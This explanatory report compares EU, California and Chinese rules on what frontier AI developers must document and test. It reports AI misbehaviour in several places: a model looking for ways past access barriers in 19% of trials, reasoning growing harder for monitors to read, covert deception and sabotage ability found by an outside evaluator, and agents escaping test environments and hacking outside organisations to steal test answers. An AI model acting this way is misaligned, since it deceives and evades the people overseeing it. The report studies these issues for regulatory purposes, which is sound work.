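Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each of their most capable models. This report is the European counterpart to the confidential model file that the FDA has proposed. The Code describes one way to comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI built into a medical device. Companies that sell those systems will have to keep a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity, starting no earlier than December 2027.

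### The technical file for a high-risk system

Article 9 of the Act will require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to test it before release against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, similar to the pass mark IDx had for its retinal software. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures, so the company chooses them unless a technical standard supplies them.

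Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics, a description of the test data, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. The company must also state how accurate it expects the system to be overall and for the specific groups of people the system will assess. With this file, an outsider could check most of the company's accuracy claims.

Annex IV is less demanding on human oversight. The file must include an assessment of the measures people need to supervise the system. Under Article 14, those people should be able to interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Annex IV also requires metrics on compliance with the Act's other requirements, which could cover oversight, but it doesn't specify a test for it. A company might therefore describe an override button in detail without measuring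 how often recruiters press it when the ranking is wrong.

| Document | Accuracy | Human oversight | Robustness and security | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Metrics, expected accuracy and signed test reports | An assessment of the measures needed | Metrics for robustness; a description of security measures | No |
| Declaration of conformity (Annex V) | No separate statement | No separate statement | No separate statement | Yes, for systems in the public database |
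| Database entry (Annex VIII) | Only in the attached instructions for use | Only in the attached instructions | Only in the attached instructions | Yes, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control |

The declaration of conformity is close to a form letter. In it, the company names itself and the system, takes sole responsibility, states that the system complies with the Act, and lists the standards it used and any outside certificate. Nobody could test the statement of compliance without the technical file.

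For most stand-alone systems, the company checks its own file. A notified body examines the files of some biometric systems, mainly where the company has not fully applied official standards. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's usual review, which for many medical devices involves a notified body. National authorities can ask any company for its file.

The instructions for use are likely to be the most useful public document. Annex VIII requires companies to upload them to an EU database, and the Act requires them to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A rejected job applicant could look up the claimed accuracy there, but not the test report that supports it. Companies must register most stand-alone systems, but not AI inside regulated products.

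### What the public can read before 2027

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Many systems already on sale by then will stay exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The Omnibus also clarifies who benefits from this exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

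A search for these documents today would therefore find very little. A company may have written a technical file early, but the high-risk rules do not yet require one.

Some medical devices are a partial exception because an older law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance. Makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must write one, and a notified body validates it. The summary covers the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the training users need, so it resembles the FDA's device summaries. A separate regulation requires a similar summary for higher-risk laboratory tests.

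Much diagnostic AI probably falls outside this requirement. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to a middle risk class by default, and reaches the top class only if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A European patient may therefore find less public information about a retinal screening product than the FDA published about IDx-DR.

### The Model Report, measure by measure

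The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could affect public health, safety, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models are not exempt if they release the weights.

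The *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial online copy of the final July 2025 text, kept by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Commitment 7 of the Code sets out in numbered measures what the Model Report must contain.

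Measure 7.1 requires the report to give the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before a user writes anything). These claims are aspirational because they describe what the developer wants the model to do. A list of refusal topics, for example, is not evidence that the model refuses. The list is still useful, because without it nobody could tell whether a given answer was intended or a failure. But no measure requires testing the model against its whole specification.

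Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer might write that its case depends on a filter that stops most requests for help with weapons. If attackers later got around the filter, Measure 7.6 would require the developer to update the report. If a developer calls a model "low risk" in a system card without stating such conditions, readers cannot tell when that judgment no longer holds.

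Measure 7.3 does the most to make claims verifiable. The developer must supply "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe the tasks, the scoring and how it tried to draw out the model's full capability. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full capability. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

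Five sample transcripts can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to check a failure rate. In OpenAI's test with office barriers, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round in 19% of trials. Five random transcripts from such a test would include at least one failure about 65% of the time. If the behaviour occurred in 5% of trials, the chance would be about 23%. Developers must also hand over any other transcript that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, which helps, but they decide which transcripts qualify.

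Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. Anyone who depends financially on the developer does not count as independent. The Code generally requires outside evaluation, except when the model is no riskier than one already assessed or when the developer searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, the developer must justify the lack of outside evaluation and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

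Measure 7.5 also requires model reports to cover anything that changes the general picture of risk. One of its examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. Supervisors use that reasoning to catch deception.

The AI Office must get access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, and Measure 7.7 allows only redactions required by national security law. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to contain only the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. People could therefore be using a model for up to three working weeks while the regulator has the argument that it is safe but not the test results.

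The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, praised the Code as far more rigorous than industry practice but criticised this measure for sharply limiting public scrutiny. System cards often contain more than the summary must, but readers cannot tell which results appear only in the confidential report.

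### Which properties a developer has to test

Honesty, deference and misuse resistance do not appear in the Code under those names. Appendix 1.3 divides possible sources of systemic risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the setting in which people use it). Appendix 1.3.2 lists the propensities, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists the affordances and other outside factors, such as the level of human oversight.

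| Property | Propensities in Appendix 1.3.2 | Related entries in 1.3.1 and 1.3.3 | Must the developer test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources; a tendency to manipulate or deceive | Ability to deceive; ability to recognise an evaluation | In part. Deception and manipulation belong to risks that every developer must assess, but everyday false statements do not |
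| Deference | Misalignment with human intent; harmful resistance to changes in its goals; power-seeking; colluding with other AI systems; acting without regard to the law | Ability to evade human oversight; level of human oversight | Yes, as part of loss of control, but the wording leaves the kind of test open |
| Misuse resistance | None that describes it directly | Vulnerability to the removal of guardrails; number and motivation of malicious actors | Yes, where the developer relies on safeguards to call a risk acceptable |

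The lists are prompts for thinking about risk, and a developer need not test each entry separately. It must consider the relevant sources when identifying the systemic risks its model poses. It must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer decides whether its model poses other risks, including those to fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected to a late draft of the Code because assessing some risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary".

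The developer must then evaluate each risk it identifies, using methods that are at least state of the art. These evaluations must examine the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that it has covered loss of control by showing that the model lacks the skill to escape supervision, without measuring whether it tries. The AI Office could reply that a state-of-the-art assessment covers both capabilities and propensities. The question becomes more pressing as models improve, because a developer can't make this argument about a model that has the skill to escape.

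OpenAI's trials in which Astra met a block from Auto-review fit the Code's definition of loss of control fairly well, because they bear on whether people can direct and stop the model. Its test of whether Astra admits that its search tool is missing is harder to classify. The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs, and a model that only occasionally fails to mention a missing tool may not qualify. A developer could leave such a test out of its Model Report and still comply. Public benchmarks have the opposite emphasis, since many measure hallucination and very few measure loss of control.

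The instructions are clearest for misuse resistance. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example by using prompts to get past the model's refusals or by retraining it to remove them. The tests must be more thorough the more the developer's case for release depends on the safeguards. A company that says its model is too weak to help someone make a weapon therefore needs to test refusals less than one that relies on them to stop a capable model from helping.

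The Code also sets rules for the quality of evaluations. Developers must use techniques that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming, and must give testers enough time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most risks. Results must be reproducible, but a developer can meet that requirement by giving its data and code only to the AI Office. The regulator may therefore be able to verify a claim in a Model Report that outsiders cannot check.

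### Limits that developers set for themselves

The Code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must write its criteria into its safety framework, the standing document that governs all its models. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify the tiers, explain how it uses them and add a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable by these criteria.

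A developer whose model poses an unacceptable risk can add protections and assess it again, so a tier, like OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, is not quite a pass mark. The Code lets developers define tiers by capabilities alone and makes propensities optional, so no tier has to cover honesty or deference. A developer could have detailed tiers for loss of control without specifying how often its model must obey an instruction to stop.

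The main argument for letting developers choose their own limits is that nobody knows enough to set good common ones. The Act's compute threshold illustrates the risk of fixing a number. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but they warned in a statement on Zacherl's site that the threshold of 10^25 operations, which once covered a handful of models, might cover hundreds within a few years. A fixed score on a hacking test could become outdated in the same way.

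CSET adds that criteria can restrain a company even if the company wrote them. When the Code came out, most developers had not defined an acceptable level of risk, so they could set one just before a release. CSET argues that writing the criteria down beforehand "ensure[s] providers cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly" before they deploy a model.

A developer must have the first version of its framework ready at least two weeks before release, but the Code sets no such lead time for later changes. The developer can change a limit it has set for itself, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. This makes it difficult to weaken a limit without the regulator's knowledge.

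Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers present value judgments as technical details, so nobody thinks to contest them. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it tests the model's abilities, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Preferring to overstate a dangerous ability rather than understate it is sensible, but it is still a value judgment. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

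In the remaining example, Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that safety should not depend on what a company happens to decide.

As a remedy, she proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the steps in a model's life where developers cannot avoid such judgments. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it. The AI Office would not dictate the decisions, but it could compare companies and ask an outlier to explain itself.

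The Code already partly covers these examples. A full Model Report would have to explain how OpenAI scored refusals (Measure 7.3), why it considered the risk from less readable reasoning acceptable (7.2), and what that change means for its safeguards (7.5). It would also have to explain the choice of outside evaluators, but not why a particular one was turned away. The taxonomy would therefore give the regulator less new information than it first appears. It would mainly make reports easier to compare, since each company now describes its choices in its own terms and at whatever length it likes. Because the taxonomy would be public, outsiders would at least know which questions a developer had to answer.

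It would not produce a pass mark, and Martino Lena does not want one, because she considers fixed standards unrealistic while the technology moves this fast. That seems right for dangerous capabilities but is less persuasive for deference, where a requirement could be modest and durable. A rule could require every developer to publish how often its model obeys a stop instruction and the minimum rate it would accept. Each company would set its own minimum, and the rule would not go out of date with the next model.

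### What the AI Office has asked for

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask developers to cooperate but could not compel them. In March one of its officials said that large companies had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, even now that it has enforcement powers.

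Since 2 August, as Christoph explains, the AI Office has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, and a developer that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the documents are not enough, the Office can test a model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

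Article 92 matters most for grading claims because it allows someone other than the developer to repeat a test. It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff to use it often. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The drafters of the Code had called for 100.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques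 de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Not every leading developer received the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that she did not name the recipients and that the Commission declined to identify them when it confirmed the requests on 1 September.

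In October Virkkunen said the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is relevant to deference. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) repeats, without independent confirmation, a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

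These questions concern the controls around a model more than the model's conduct. Containment limits the damage when a model exceeds its instructions, and monitoring can catch people who misuse it. Judging by the public descriptions, none of the questions covered how often a model deceives its users or ignores a correction. The AI Office may already have such figures in the Model Reports, which outsiders cannot see.

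*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic date from October, so they may have been a second round after those of August. Both companies have replied. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the answers. It is reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies.

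## What California requires developers to publish, and the first dispute over it

California makes developers report mainly to the public, whereas a European Model Report goes to a regulator. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to post their safety rules and a report on each new model on their websites. No agency automatically gets a fuller version of the test results. A developer that redacts a document must keep the missing information for five years but does not have to send it to anyone.

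SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. SB 53 requires none of these. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

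### Who must write what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

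| Document | Who must write it | Required content | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | How the developer approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds and safeguards | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to get in touch | The public |
| Risk section of that report | Large developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | The public |
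| Internal-use summary | Large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | The Office of Emergency Services |

Outsiders can't easily check which developers are covered, because usually only the developer knows how much computation it used. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists this among the points the department must consider when it reviews the definitions, to find ones that other parties can verify.

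The safety framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The law doesn't set these thresholds, name a test or specify a result that a model must reach. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

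But a large developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes, so the law can be stricter for some companies than for others. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports an example found by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such commitments. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the Attorney General could now sue under it over a similar breach.

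This gives developers a reason to promise less. Gallagher calls Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework significantly thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and says it sets out risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

Developers also help decide when a changed model needs a new report, because each framework must explain how the company determines that a modification is substantial. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card.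 Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model.

### Reports that only the state reads

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. If only the company's own staff use a model, the only regular account of its risks is the confidential internal-use summary, due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. Developers submit the summary through a portal on the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can use the same portal to report incidents.

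The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

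California's public records law does not cover these reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated overview each year, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Readers will probably be unable to match an incident to the system card that preceded it.

### What counts as catastrophic

The required risk assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

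Everyday dishonesty falls outside this definition because a chatbot that invents a source, or hides that its search tool was missing, is very unlikely to cause harm on that scale in one incident. The law does say that developers must report cases where a model has deceived them, but no clause requires them to measure how often their models mislead people.

SB 53 covers deference more directly, since evading control is one of the three dangers it lists. But the law requires a harm so large that most of what developers measure is still excluded. For example, GPT-6 Astra's attempts to get past office access barriers would matter under SB 53 only if OpenAI treated them as evidence about a much larger loss of control.

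The law covers misuse unevenly. Its definition includes help with weapons, unless the same information is publicly available. It includes hacking only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal gang directed the model at each step would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

Developers publish results on all three properties anyway, and a company can include an honesty test in its framework. If a company drops such a test from its next card, SB 53 provides no remedy unless the framework promised the test.

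### False statements and fines

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to filings, so it should also cover launch posts and interviews. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

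A precise claim is easier to prove false than a vague one. A company takes on more legal risk by saying "the model refused 98% of weapons requests" than by saying "we design our models to refuse weapons requests", because it could defend the second statement by showing that it had tried. The ban on false statements therefore does little to make developers replace stated aims with tested claims, and might even discourage some from giving figures.

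Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty clause, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. It applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The company treated it as its first model with "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached that level, but chose to be cautious because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

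A High rating brings extra safeguards, some of them to stop customers from misusing the model. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework also requires safeguards in case the model itself acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these misalignment safeguards and had therefore broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

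In a note in the card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any High model that staff use internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

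If OpenAI's reading is right, the outcome of the dispute depends on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts.

The rest of the card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor. An attack counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. OpenAI took the results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI may well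 have been right about the model's autonomy, but nobody outside the company could settle the question, because OpenAI had not said in advance what result would prove it wrong.

The critics' reading makes the commitment much easier to check, because a High rating alone would trigger the safeguards. On that reading, the card is nearly enough to decide the case against OpenAI. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI thought the monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found low but non-zero rates of covert deception. Apollo added that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any it had tested before, and that such gains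 may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm.

The critics seem to have the better case on the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that two other close readers of safety frameworks, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same view. OpenAI also wrote the rule and could have corrected it before the launch, as The Midas Project pointed out. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework by publishing the new text with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI instead explained its reading in a system card and promised clearer wording in later versions.

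OpenAI disclosed its interpretation, which made it harder to argue that it had misled anyone about its compliance. But the good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse the missing safeguards if a court decided that the framework required them. No court has ruled on this, and in February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

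### What the Attorney General did next

The state's public action came after a different event, in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February dispute. He argued that these models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the misalignment safeguards should have been in place even on OpenAI's reading.

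Other critics told Nolan that the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought so too, but he pointed out that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. A term in OpenAI's framework had again left outsiders unable to tell whether a commitment applied. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

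According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This is consistent with the law's definitions. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer counts only if catastrophic risk is also materially higher. OpenAI did not yet have to publish a transparency report on one of the models because it was unreleased.

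In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

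The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but not SB 53. Plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes, so the suit could still rely on SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. At trial, the state would have to prove this with internal company evidence that no published card would supply.

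### Trust but verify

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led a long defence of the law's approach, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It argues that if lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and requires them to disclose the results, while government bodies check the disclosures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

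The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this some support. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card because both were public, and it found the mismatch in less than a week. OpenAI had to defend its reading in public, whereas without the law it could have answered that the framework was voluntary.

SB 53 is much weaker on checking. It gives no agency the power to test models, which the EU's AI Office has, and it requires no audit. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the developer decides whether to file one. Employees who report violations are protected from retaliation, and the Attorney General can demand documents. Both safeguards depend on someone suspecting a problem, and the subpoena to OpenAI came more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that California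 needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Gallagher doubts that audits alone would help. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She wants an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts, and a government regulator to oversee that body. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is stronger because it does not try to define them.

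Ball's point is a good reason not to write a hacking threshold into a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company leave its own terms undefined. California could require each developer to state which test and which result would trigger each safeguard it promises. OpenAI would still have chosen the test for long-range autonomy, but it would have had to do so before releasing the model.

### Other states, and changes since August

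New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up a state office to oversee them.

OpenAI has changed its position on California's SB 53. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged the state not to duplicate what developers already do under similar regimes, such as the EU's Code of Practice. A year later, the company called for the law to be strengthened.

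The governor's deadline to sign bills from California's 2026 legislative session was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Moses lists two new laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and a court may consider their audits if someone later sues over harm. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving these auditors. AB 1405 requires everyone who audits AI systems to register and meet independence standards, starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

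Newsom went further in an executive order on 18 September. He told state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to make recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November. Most would need new legislation. California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent.

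## China's filing rules, which set numerical pass marks

Chinese regulators use a national standard that sets the tests and limits, whereas California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which does not publish them.

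### How a service gets a filing number

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to fit most chatbots. Article 2 (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2024) covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that don't offer their models to that public.

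The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains the filing process to local companies. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC and assesses its own service. It then submits a safety assessment report with its test questions, list of blocked keywords, rules for labelling training data, user agreement and privacy policy. It also provides test accounts, some with its moderation filters switched on and some with them off, so officials can see how the model behaves without them. Provincial officials review the documents and run a technical test. If the service fails, the company changes the model or the paperwork and tries again. If it passes, the national office reviews it again and issues a filing number.

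Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang as reporting that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators treated registration more like a licence. The two rounds of review in Guangzhou favour Sheehan's description. So does the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), which describes a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant as "approved for operation" after several national authorities had reviewed it.

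A company whose app calls a model someone else has already filed follows a lighter procedure. It registers the app with the provincial office and does not submit a safety assessment report. By the end of 2025 companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

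According to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), the public list gives each model's name, company, region and filing number. Apps must also display the model's name and filing number. Neither the list nor the app has to show a score, so the public record contains no claim about any of the three properties, even where the CAC holds a test result.

### The self-assessment and its three tests

The pass marks first appeared in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published in February 2024. A company marked each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attached evidence. It could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. A self-assessment report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for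 the assessment and the person responsible for the legal review. A company that missed a requirement could still submit a report, with an explanation and a plan to fix the problem.

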